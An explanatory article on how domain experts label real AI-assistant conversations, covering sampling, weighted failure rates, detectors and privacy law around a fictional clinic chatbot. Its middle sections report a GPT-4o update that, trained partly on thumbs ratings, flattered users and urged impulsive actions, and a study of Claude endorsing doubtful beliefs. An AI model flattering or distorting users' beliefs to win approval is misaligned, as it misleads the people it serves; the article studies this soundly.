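# Expert Labelling of Real Conversations to Evaluate AI Assistants

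## What expert labelling of conversations is for

Expert labelling of conversations is a way to evaluate AI assistants. People with professional knowledge of a field read real conversations between an assistant and its users and record, in a fixed format, where the assistant did well and where it failed. For example, nurses review a health assistant, lawyers review one that answers questions about tenancies, and experienced support staff review one that handles refunds. The organisation that runs the assistant uses the results to learn how often and how it fails, fix it, and check whether the fix worked.

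Experts label conversations because users often can't judge an assistant's answers themselves. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together doesn't know the answer, so a well-written wrong answer looks to them much like a right one.

In an invented example, a clinic runs a messaging assistant on its website, built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Patients ask it about appointments, prescriptions, test results and symptoms. It can search the clinic's advice pages, look up free appointments and hand a conversation to the duty nurse. It handles 20,000 conversations a month. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or full-time work for about six nurses.

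One evening, a patient tells an AI assistant that she has had a terrible headache since lunchtime, and that it came on all at once while she was washing up. She asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The assistant says it is sorry to hear that and explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some blood pressure tablets, so paracetamol is usually the better choice. It advises her to keep to the dose on the packet, drink some water, rest in a dark room, and book an appointment if the headache hasn't gone in two days. She thanks the assistant and presses thumbs-up.

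A nurse would fail this reply because of the words "all at once". A severe headache that starts suddenly can mean bleeding around the brain, so the patient needs emergency care before any advice about painkillers, and waiting two days, as the reply suggests, could kill her. A lay reader would pass the reply because it is kind and clear, answers the question, and gives sound advice about ibuprofen.

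The case is realistic. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the British public talk through medical scenarios with chatbots. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of this kind of bleed, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, most often chose self-care for a sudden severe headache. This is weak evidence about how an assistant would advise a patient, because Harada's prompts told the model to answer as a layperson would. But Harada is still right to warn that anyone who judged such replies on fluency and general plausibility would easily miss the error.

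In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes, a physician described the same problem in replies that sound professional but lack "the context that makes an answer safe". The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025), which covers Adobe's assistant for marketing staff, ranks errors by whether the user can notice them and recover, and its worst class is "Answer looks right, but is wrong".

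### The terms

*Interaction data* are records of what users and an assistant said and did in actual use, such as the clinic's 20,000 monthly conversations with their times, thumbs ratings and bookings. A *transcript* is the text of one conversation, in order. A *turn* is one user message and the reply to it. The headache conversation has two turns because the user asks about ibuprofen and then thanks the assistant.

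A *trace* is a transcript together with the assistant's hidden steps, such as searches, retrieved documents and tool calls (requests to other software, like the appointment calendar). The trace of the headache conversation might show that the assistant searched only for ibuprofen and blood pressure and never opened the clinic's page on emergencies. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, uses both "transcript" and "trace" for the complete record. The distinction is still useful because a nurse can fail the reply from the transcript alone, while whoever has to repair the assistant will want the trace.

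A *domain expert* is a person with training or practice in the field the conversation is about, such as a nurse or doctor for symptoms, or perhaps a receptionist for a muddled booking. A *label* is a recorded judgement about a conversation or part of one, such as "fail". It often comes with a *failure category*, a named and defined kind of mistake, such as "missed an emergency". A good label includes reasons. In an example from hamel.dev's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals*, an assistant asked a user how working with a colleague had gone, the user had no feedback, and the assistant said that was no problem. The exchange was polite, but it was labelled "fail", partly because the assistant never tried to find out why the user had nothing to say.

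A *rubric* is a written list of pass-or-fail criteria for a reply, such as "tells the patient to seek emergency care when the symptoms require it". A *reference set*, which many teams call a gold set, is a collection of conversations with settled expert labels. The clinic's reference set would include the headache conversation. An *automatic grader*, or LLM judge, is a program, usually a language model with instructions, that labels conversations without a person. The clinic could use one to check all 20,000 conversations for missed emergencies, and would compare its labels with the experts' labels in the reference set to decide whether it is reliable.

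### Why thumbs are not labels

Many assistants show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply, but the tally is an unreliable measure of quality because few people click and those who do are unusual. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that the share of interactions with feedback is often below a few percent, and that users click when something delighted them or, far more often, when something broke.

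Suppose 18,000 of the clinic's 20,000 conversations leave the patient satisfied, 1% of satisfied patients press thumbs-up, and 10% of dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down. The clinic collects 180 thumbs up and 200 down, so its dashboard shows 47% approval when the true figure is 90%. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a live deployment with a similar gap, where approval was 34% in the raw feedback and 83% after correction, although the 83% appears to be a statistical estimate too. Their own correction groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by their real share of traffic. In simulations, its estimates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true figure, but only when the operator supplied a rough idea of how people use the thumbs.

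Even after a perfect correction, the headache conversation would still count as good, because Morandi and Viswanathan define a good interaction as one that a human would rate satisfactory, and the patient was satisfied. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which gathered users' ratings and notes on their conversations, has the same limitation. One user who had asked for 25 reputable sources reported that only four were useful. The paper describes this single report as almost certainly an undercount, since users who accept an answer without checking it have nothing to report.

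User feedback is still useful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared revisions that models wrote with and without seeing the user's feedback. The revisions written with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, and automatic graders frequently failed to recognise the better version. Users also know what they wanted, which a nurse may not. A thumbs-down is a good reason for the clinic to review a conversation, but thumbs-downs don't give a reliable count of failures.

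### Why training preferences are not labels either

Developers also collect human judgements to train models. Usually a rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. These preferences are relative. If two replies to the headache patient both recommend paracetamol and a dark room, the rater picks the kinder one, and the record doesn't show that both were dangerous. When experts label replies, they judge each one against a standard, so the clinic can count how many fell short.

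Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also be used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, whose training included an added reward based on these ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. The company thinks that the added reward and several other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting this behaviour. The update had done well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

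The episode is decent evidence for listening to experts, though these testers were designers of model behaviour, not professionals in an outside field. It is better evidence for recording what experts notice. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy, so the testers' unease remained an impression, and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers it had.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in live use, notes that users often skip the thumbs button on an early clarifying question and press it on the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs favours long answers over questions. But the nurse would have wanted the assistant to ask how the headache began and whether other symptoms came with it.

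### Why written tests are not enough

Anyone can test a model on questions with known answers. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach evaluation to engineers, and their hamel.dev guide, *AI Evals*, distinguishes benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, from checks on whether a particular product does its job. A top score on a graduate-level science benchmark, for example, gives little information about whether an assistant cancelled the right order.

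Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios written by doctors, and assigned each person either one of three models from 2024 or whatever help they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models a whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with those same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the people without them. Exam questions on matching topics did not predict users' poor results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Patients simulated by another language model did not predict users' results well either. They did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the humans' results.

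These models are old now, and newer ones may be better at getting the facts from people. But most of the medical knowledge was already there in 2024. The breakdown was in the exchange between person and model, which exam questions don't include.

Written cases are still useful. The clinic can write twenty messages about sudden headaches and test the assistant on them before launch, without waiting for a patient to have a haemorrhage. But it can't learn from them how often the assistant misses a haemorrhage in practice.

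### What real conversations add, and what they lack

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, filtered two large public collections of chatbot conversations down to about 11,000 in which people sought health information. Of these, 55% were a single turn and 18% ran to four or more. The messages were short and often left out important information. One person asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. Bean and colleagues found the same pattern when they read 30 of their transcripts. Sixteen opening messages gave only partial information, and in 7 of those conversations the user added symptoms later. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did much worse when the context arrived over several turns than when they had it all at the start.

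Real users also push the assistant toward particular answers. Paruchuri and colleagues classed about 23% of messages asking about treatment as leading questions, of the form "will this drug work for my condition?" Two clinicians checked 75 of these, and both judged the treatment inappropriate in 18. Someone writing test questions might not think to include these, and would find it even harder to guess how common they are. The proportions won't carry over exactly to the clinic, so it has to read its own conversations. A language model did most of the sorting in the study, and the conversations came from general chatbots, where people may behave differently than they do with their own clinic.

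Real conversations, unlike exam questions, have no answer key. Nobody at the clinic knows what was wrong with the headache patient, and nobody will unless she turns up in its records. The nurse's label takes the place of the missing answer, and the nurse bases it on the advice rather than the outcome. Even if the headache turns out to have been a migraine, the reply still fails, because nothing the patient had written ruled out a bleed.

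### The cycle

The work repeats in a cycle. The clinic draws a sample from the month's 20,000 conversations and, before labelling starts, removes or masks details that could identify patients. Nurses label the sample, first with free notes, which researchers call open coding, and later with named failure categories and a rubric. Some conversations go to two nurses so that the clinic can measure how far they agree beyond chance, using a statistic such as kappa. A fixed procedure called *adjudication* settles their disagreements. The developers then fix the problems the nurses found, perhaps by having the assistant check every report of severe pain for signs of an emergency. They run the new version on stored cases, then the clinic draws a fresh sample and the nurses label it to measure the assistant's performance again.

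Maharaj and colleagues run a loop much like this on Adobe's assistant, which became generally available in June 2024. Their annotators answer a series of narrow questions that determine an error's severity, experts resolve the disagreements, and the labelled conversations go into shared sets that the company refreshes every quarter. The target is to bring the errors that users can't detect below 5%. Husain and Shankar report shorter cycles, typically two to four weeks, and suggest at least 100 fresh traces in each. The right interval depends mostly on how quickly the assistant changes. If the clinic rewrites its assistant's instructions every two weeks but labels only once a quarter, most of the conversations its nurses read will come from versions it has already replaced.

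## Choosing which conversations to read

The clinic's nurses have time to read a few hundred of the month's 20,000 conversations. Which ones they read limits the failures they can find and determines whether the clinic can estimate a failure rate from their labels. Before sampling, the clinic has to decide what counts as one item and which dates to sample from.

### One reply, one conversation or one trace

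The smallest sensible item to label is a single reply. A nurse can label it quickly, and the label points to the words that were wrong. But some failures appear only over several turns, such as when an assistant contradicts its earlier advice or gives the same answer each time a patient rephrases the question. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort what users believed, valued or did. Where Claude endorsed doubtful beliefs, the problem usually grew as the conversation went on. A reviewer who read a single reply from the middle might notice only mild flattery.

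For the clinic, a better default is to read the whole conversation, plus the full trace whenever the assistant used a tool. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, point out that an assistant can keep up a fluent, friendly conversation while its actions fail. If the clinic's assistant tells a patient that her appointment is cancelled when the calendar rejected the request, the transcript shows no sign of the failure. Traces take longer to read, though. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts to get through more of them. That seems risky for a health assistant, because patients often add symptoms partway through.

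Counting by reply or by conversation also changes the rates. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied about 6,300 conversations between Google developers and a coding assistant. Developers had pressed a thumbs button on 0.6% of the turns, and those same clicks fell in 2% of the conversations. Failure rates per reply and per conversation can differ in the same way, so the clinic should pick one and keep to it. If it draws replies at random, long conversations will also supply more of the sample than short ones.

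### The time window

A failure rate applies to the period its conversations came from, because people's questions change. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that health topics were 33% more common, and programming topics 52% less common, when participants used GPT-4o than when they used ChatGPT's older model, GPT-3.5. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), writing tasks often made up a third to a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024, but conversational and personal topics grew later.

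The clinic should therefore draw from the latest full month, and treat the weeks before and after any change to the assistant as separate periods. The window should include nights and weekends, when a patient with worrying symptoms has fewer people to ask. The hamel.dev guide advises a full review after any significant change, such as a new model or new instructions, and after any incident or surge in complaints. Between reviews it suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week, focusing on outliers. Batches that small can reveal an obvious new fault, but they can't reliably track the failure rate. If one conversation in fifteen fails, about a quarter of random batches of 20 will contain no failures.

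### Ways to draw the sample

*Random sampling* gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so the share that fails in the sample estimates the share that failed in the whole month, subject to chance error. It is also the best way to find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, because it requires no theory about where the failures are. The drawback is that the nurses will spend most of their time on conversations that went well.

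The clinic can instead use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the conversations into groups, by topic or length for example, and reading a set number from each. This helps most when failure rates differ a lot between groups. Sharma and colleagues found potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and under 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of the traffic, so about 40% of a random sample would come from the topic with the least to find. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends oversampling groups that are small but critical, such as mental health crises, though this only covers groups that someone thought to define.

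Another way to narrow the search is to look for warning signals, such as a patient repeating a question, asking for a human or pressing thumbs-down. Chen and colleagues tested similar signals on conversations between AI agents and simulated airline and shop customers. They used simple rules, without a language model, to detect patterns such as rephrased requests, thanks and failed tool calls. Three annotators, who didn't know which method had picked each conversation, judged whether it gave a developer enough evidence to form an idea for improving the agent. By majority vote, 82 of the 100 conversations picked by signals did, compared with 74 of 100 picked for length and 54 of 100 picked at random. The gap between signals and length could be chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules won't find conversations that are fluent, unremarkable and factually wrong. The headache conversation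 fits that description well, and its clearest signal is the patient's thanks, which their system treats as a mark of success.

Users' tone has the same weakness. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the feeling in developers' messages and got a positive or negative signal from about 8% of turns, over 13 times as many as from the thumbs buttons. When they checked a sample by hand, the model's label was right 75% of the time. But they caution that a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. Thumbs ratings can even lead reviewers away from problematic conversations. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

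*Automatic clustering* groups conversations by similarity, without anyone naming the groups beforehand. Typically, a model turns each conversation, or a summary of it, into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups those with similar numbers. Reviewers then read a few conversations from each cluster. This can reveal unplanned uses, such as patients asking the clinic's assistant to interpret scans from another hospital. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, warn that the result depends on which features the algorithm compares and how it forms the groups. Clusters may also reflect topic more than quality. The headache conversation could easily be in a cluster with dozens of harmless ones about painkillers, and a nurse who read three of them would probably miss it.

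Husain and Shankar advise exploring widely at first and relying more on signals as the team learns what goes wrong. They also recommend keeping some random conversations in every batch to catch failures the current signals miss.

### Failures that users never mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many failures pass without complaint. They used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals, explicit material and attempts to trick the model from the English conversations, then drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

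Language models rather than human experts labelled the 100,000 conversations. Potts and Sudhof read samples to work out the categories. They then supervised two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which labelled trial batches, compared their disagreements and refined the instructions. In the final procedure, three models tagged each conversation's turns with signals such as a factual error by the assistant or a correction by the user. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation had failed.

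It labelled 63% of the conversations as failures. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these and visibly reacted in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see it break. Patients can't test medical advice that way, so complaints to the clinic will probably reveal a smaller share of failures than complaints about a coding assistant would.

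The 79% probably overstates the problem. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so they had no later turn in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, where the user stops writing before the problem seems solved, but some of those users may have had what they needed. The labels are also uncertain. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of failure labels, but both worked from the same report of tags. When each read the conversations directly, agreement fell to 86%. Neither figure measures agreement with a person who knows the subject.

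Because the models in WildChat are old, Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) write new replies to 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%. A drop that large is probably real, though Opus 4.6 graded its own replies and those of the other newer models. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is weak evidence that users of newer models stay silent, because no user saw these replies. The 50% from the longer conversations is more useful, and it is still too high to rely on complaints to find failures.

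### From labels to a failure rate

Suppose that 2,000 of the clinic's 20,000 conversations contain a warning signal, such as a repeated question, and the other 18,000 don't. The nurses read 200 randomly chosen conversations from each group. They fail 60 of the flagged conversations and 8 of the unflagged ones.

| Group | Conversations in the month | Read | Failed | Failure rate | Estimated failures in the month |
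|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 600 |
| Unflagged | 18,000 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 720 |
| All | 20,000 | 400 | 68 | 6.6% (weighted) | 1,320 |

The nurses failed 68 of the 400 conversations they read, or 17%. This overstates the assistant's failure rate because half of the sample came from flagged conversations, which fail more often but make up only a tenth of the traffic. Each flagged conversation the nurses read represents 10 in the month, and each unflagged one represents 90. The 60 flagged failures therefore represent 600 and the 8 unflagged failures represent 720, for a total of 1,320 failures in 20,000 conversations, or 6.6%. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic gives the same result: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%.

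To find the margin of error, the clinic takes each group's share of traffic *W*, failure rate *p* and number read *n*, calculates *W*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*, and adds the results. The square root of the total is the standard error, and 1.96 times that gives the usual 95% margin:

1.96 × √(0.1² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.9² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.025

The failure rate is therefore 6.6%, give or take 2.5 points. Over 90% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the unflagged group, because that group is so large.

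By this estimate, over half of all failures are in conversations with no warning signal. The estimate is based on only eight failures, so the true rate in the unflagged group could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, and the group's share of all failures could be anywhere from a third to 70%. Even at the low end, the clinic would miss hundreds of failures a month if it read only flagged conversations.

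A random sample of 400 would have given nearly the same margin, 2.4 points, but the nurses would have found only about 26 failures instead of 68. If they had read 80 flagged and 320 unflagged conversations, the margin would have narrowed to 2.2 points and they would have found about 37 failures. The right split depends on whether the clinic mainly wants to find failures it can fix or to estimate the failure rate precisely.

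Halving the margin of error takes four times as much reading. With a failure rate near 6.6%, 100 random conversations give a margin of about 5 percentage points, 400 give 2.4 and 1,600 give 1.2. At three minutes each, 1,600 conversations would take 80 hours to read. The total number of conversations on the service hardly affects the margin, so a much larger service would need about the same sample.

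An unweighted figure can be much further from the true one than 17% is from 6.6%. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) drew on 59,316 conversations with human sales agents, of which 319, or about 0.5%, had a verified conversion (roughly, a sale). Its sample had 25 conversations that led to a conversion and 35 that didn't, so the sample's conversion rate was 42%. The paper warns that the sample's proportions don't reflect the population's.

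*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations, keeps two samples apart for this reason. It calculates every rate from a proportional sample, in which only 40 of the 1,169 usable messages required memory of earlier conversations. A separate search found 364 more such messages, which are used only as cases. The benchmark also records which sample each message came from and never changes that record. The clinic should do the same, because nobody can work out a conversation's weight later without a record of how it entered the sample.

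### Failures too rare to meet by chance

Suppose the nurses read 300 random conversations and find no missed emergencies. If 1 in 100 conversations contained one, the chance of drawing 300 without any would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The nurses can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* conversations with no failures. A rate of 1% would mean 200 missed emergencies a month at the clinic, so finding none in 300 conversations is not very reassuring.

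Random sampling is impractical for finding rare events. OpenAI estimates that about 1 in 10,000 messages to ChatGPT shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 300 messages would have a 3% chance of including one, and someone would have to read about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing one.

### Searching with a detector

To collect rare failures, the clinic has to search for them, perhaps with a keyword list or an automatic grader. The *sensitivity*, or recall, of such a detector is the share of real cases it catches. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are real cases. Low precision wastes the nurses' time, but they can see that happening. Low sensitivity is harder to notice because the nurses never see the missed cases.

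When failures are rare, a large share of a grader's flags can be false even if it is very accurate. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. They calculate that if 0.1% of views involve a violation and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. At the clinic, those rates would mean about 20 real cases and 20 false alarms a month. A formula can correct the count, but the clinic would first need to know the grader's error rates.

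Dobi and colleagues also show how a detector can guide sampling without biasing the estimate. A model scores each post for risk, and riskier posts get a higher chance of selection, but every post has some chance. The analysis then divides each sampled post's contribution by its chance of selection, just as the clinic multiplied its failures by 10 and 90. If the risk model gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not systematically wrong, though bad labels can still bias it.

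Measuring a detector's sensitivity requires reading conversations it did not flag, which is slow when failures are rare. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), reviewers aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and hoped to verify 100 violations in total. They struggled to reach that number even though half of the planned sample was flagged, and their estimates of sensitivity remained very uncertain.

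Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They looked for conversations in which a user raised suicide or self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources, such as a hotline number. A language model checked each conversation four times. For the 10,000 conversations from September 2025, one flag was enough, and 576 qualified. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers required three flags for the 10,000 from December, and 224 qualified. Most of the drop came from the stricter threshold, since 318 of the September conversations had only one or two flags. Under the December threshold, 258 of the September conversations would have qualified.

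Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of the 800 flagged conversations. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicide or self-harm content in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of these and failed to in three. Stamatis and colleagues prominently report the failure rate as 0.38%, which is three of the 800 flagged conversations. The same three failures are 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases and 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations. In two of the three, Ash gave the user crisis resources in a later session, so even the count of three depends on judging each conversation separately.

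These percentages exclude failures in conversations that the model did not flag. To look for those, clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing which ones the model had flagged. They found six with suicide or self-harm content, and Ash had offered resources in all six. The model had flagged all six along with five others, so its precision was 55% and its measured sensitivity was 100%. But with only six cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 conversations is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.5%, or 100 failures in 20,000 conversations. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that the random sample could miss rare but serious kinds of failure.

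The clinic can use a detector to find missed emergencies, but it should keep the same detector and threshold from month to month if it wants to compare the results. If it has to change either one, it can run the old and new versions on the same month's conversations to see how much of the difference in results comes from the change.

### How many conversations each stage needs

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) give rough numbers for each stage of the work, which are practitioners' rules of thumb rather than research findings. They suggest starting with 100 varied traces to discover what goes wrong. A person should annotate at least the first 30 before asking an AI agent to suggest failures, because early suggestions can bias the reader's judgement. The reader continues past 100 for as long as new traces reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing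 categories.

A hundred conversations is enough to find common failures. In a random sample of that size, a failure that affects 3% of conversations has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 1% has only a 63% chance. So when new kinds of failure stop appearing, the clinic has probably seen the common ones but may have missed dangerous ones that are rare.

Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples, including both passes and failures, for each kind of failure an automatic grader has to detect. Where possible, the set used to refine the grader and the set used for its final test should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures, so the two sets together need 60 to 100 failures of each kind. If the clinic's assistant missed an emergency in 1 of 200 conversations, the nurses would have to read about 12,000 to 20,000 random conversations to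 find that many, so in practice they would have to search for likely cases instead. Checks that ordinary code can make, such as whether a calendar request used the right date, may need only a few passing and failing examples for each rule.

In the last stage, the clinic would build a set of cases to rerun whenever the assistant changes. Husain and Shankar say that these sets often grow to 100 examples or more. They say coverage should determine the size, so the set should include every important task and every known failure while staying cheap enough to run often. Because the clinic would choose these cases for coverage, the share that passes would not estimate how often patients get good advice.

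## Protecting the people in the conversations

Before a nurse opens any of the 400 conversations in the sample, the clinic has to settle whether she may read them. Patients write to the assistant to get help, and one conversation can contain a name, a phone number and a pregnancy that nobody else knows about. Masking the name makes the reading less intrusive, but the clinic still needs a legal basis for it and has to tell patients that people may see what they write.

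### What users know about human readers

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the internal name Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes the work using leaked documents and real prompts. The contractors may see a whole conversation. According to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026), a summary of Cox's reporting, they check whether the reply answers the question and look for flattery, condescension, emojis, stock AI phrasing and false claims to have a human life, such as "as a chef, I like to...". They flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy.

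The contractors mostly review the assistant's manner, which weakens the case for showing them anything private. They could do much of the work of checking for emojis without seeing a patient's symptoms, whereas a nurse would need those symptoms to tell whether a reply missed an emergency.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. But the contractors can see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person from one conversation to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that the summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

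*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found that about 65% of memories recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Such facts can still identify someone when combined, so Garimella also joined each person's memories to estimate the risk from the whole profile. Neither study examined the summaries given to Project Lily's reviewers, which may contain less, but a summary of past conversations still partly undoes the protection gained by removing the username.

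The clinic's equivalent would be the patient's medical record. A sensible rule is to show the nurse exactly what the assistant could see when it replied. If that included the patient's list of medicines, the nurse needs the list to judge the reply. Otherwise, she can judge whether the assistant should have asked what the patient takes.

Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about this, but pointed to a help page after publication. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations.

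OpenAI discloses on its help page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services* that authorised staff and outside service providers may see conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve the models. It limits access to people who need it, logs that access, and requires training in security and privacy. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. OpenAI updates the page often, so the wording may have changed since Cox's report. The current wording covers Project Lily, but a user who reads that "a limited number" of people may have access would hardly expect hundreds of contractors to rate whole conversations.

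Users can opt out of only the last of the four purposes. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, but users can turn it off in the settings. The company excludes temporary chats, although it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It also excludes business, education and healthcare workspaces by default.

The opt-out has gaps that a clinic should not copy. It covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and a user who has opted out but then presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down may release the entire conversation for training. Probably few people understand a thumbs-up as permission to use everything above it. Deletion is also incomplete, because OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from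 the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons.

Other companies differ in how they tell users about human review. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review, and Constantin reports that this applies to users who switch the setting on and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. Going by these descriptions, Anthropic gives users the clearest choice, while Google's notice is the clearest. Meta's contractors told reporters that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies, as Smith (2025) recounted in *Fortune*. Only four workers gave these accounts, which is too few to establish how often this happened.

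The clinic could easily improve on a help page by putting a notice above the message box. The notice would tell patients that nurses read some conversations to check the assistant's advice, include a link for refusing, and promise that refusing won't affect their care.

### What the law asks for

A company may have to tell users about reviewers even if the reviewers can't find out who the users are. On 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that an organisation needn't tell people who will receive their data if the recipient can't identify them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the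 SRB could connect the codes to people. Some of them complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed that the SRB should have told them.

The Court held that whether coded comments are personal data for the company that receives them depends on that company. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of working out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. The Court treated the SRB's duty to tell people about the transfer as a separate question, and assessed it from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. The SRB knew who had written them, so it had to tell the authors about the transfer, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them.

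So if the clinic sends coded transcripts to nurses at another company, it should tell patients about those nurses when the patients write in, even if the nurses could never identify anyone. Constantin applies the same reasoning to OpenAI and its contractors. This seems right, but the argument comes from a case about an EU body, which falls under a separate data protection law with closely matching rules. Besides giving notice, the clinic needs a lawful basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for using the conversations, and it has to meet an additional condition because they concern health. Consent is one way to satisfy both requirements, but not the only one.

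In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA allows a clinic to use patients' information for quality assessment without each patient's authorisation. The clinic must limit the information to the minimum necessary, and it needs a contract with any outside company that handles the records on its behalf. The rule applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't cover what a person tells a consumer chatbot about their health.

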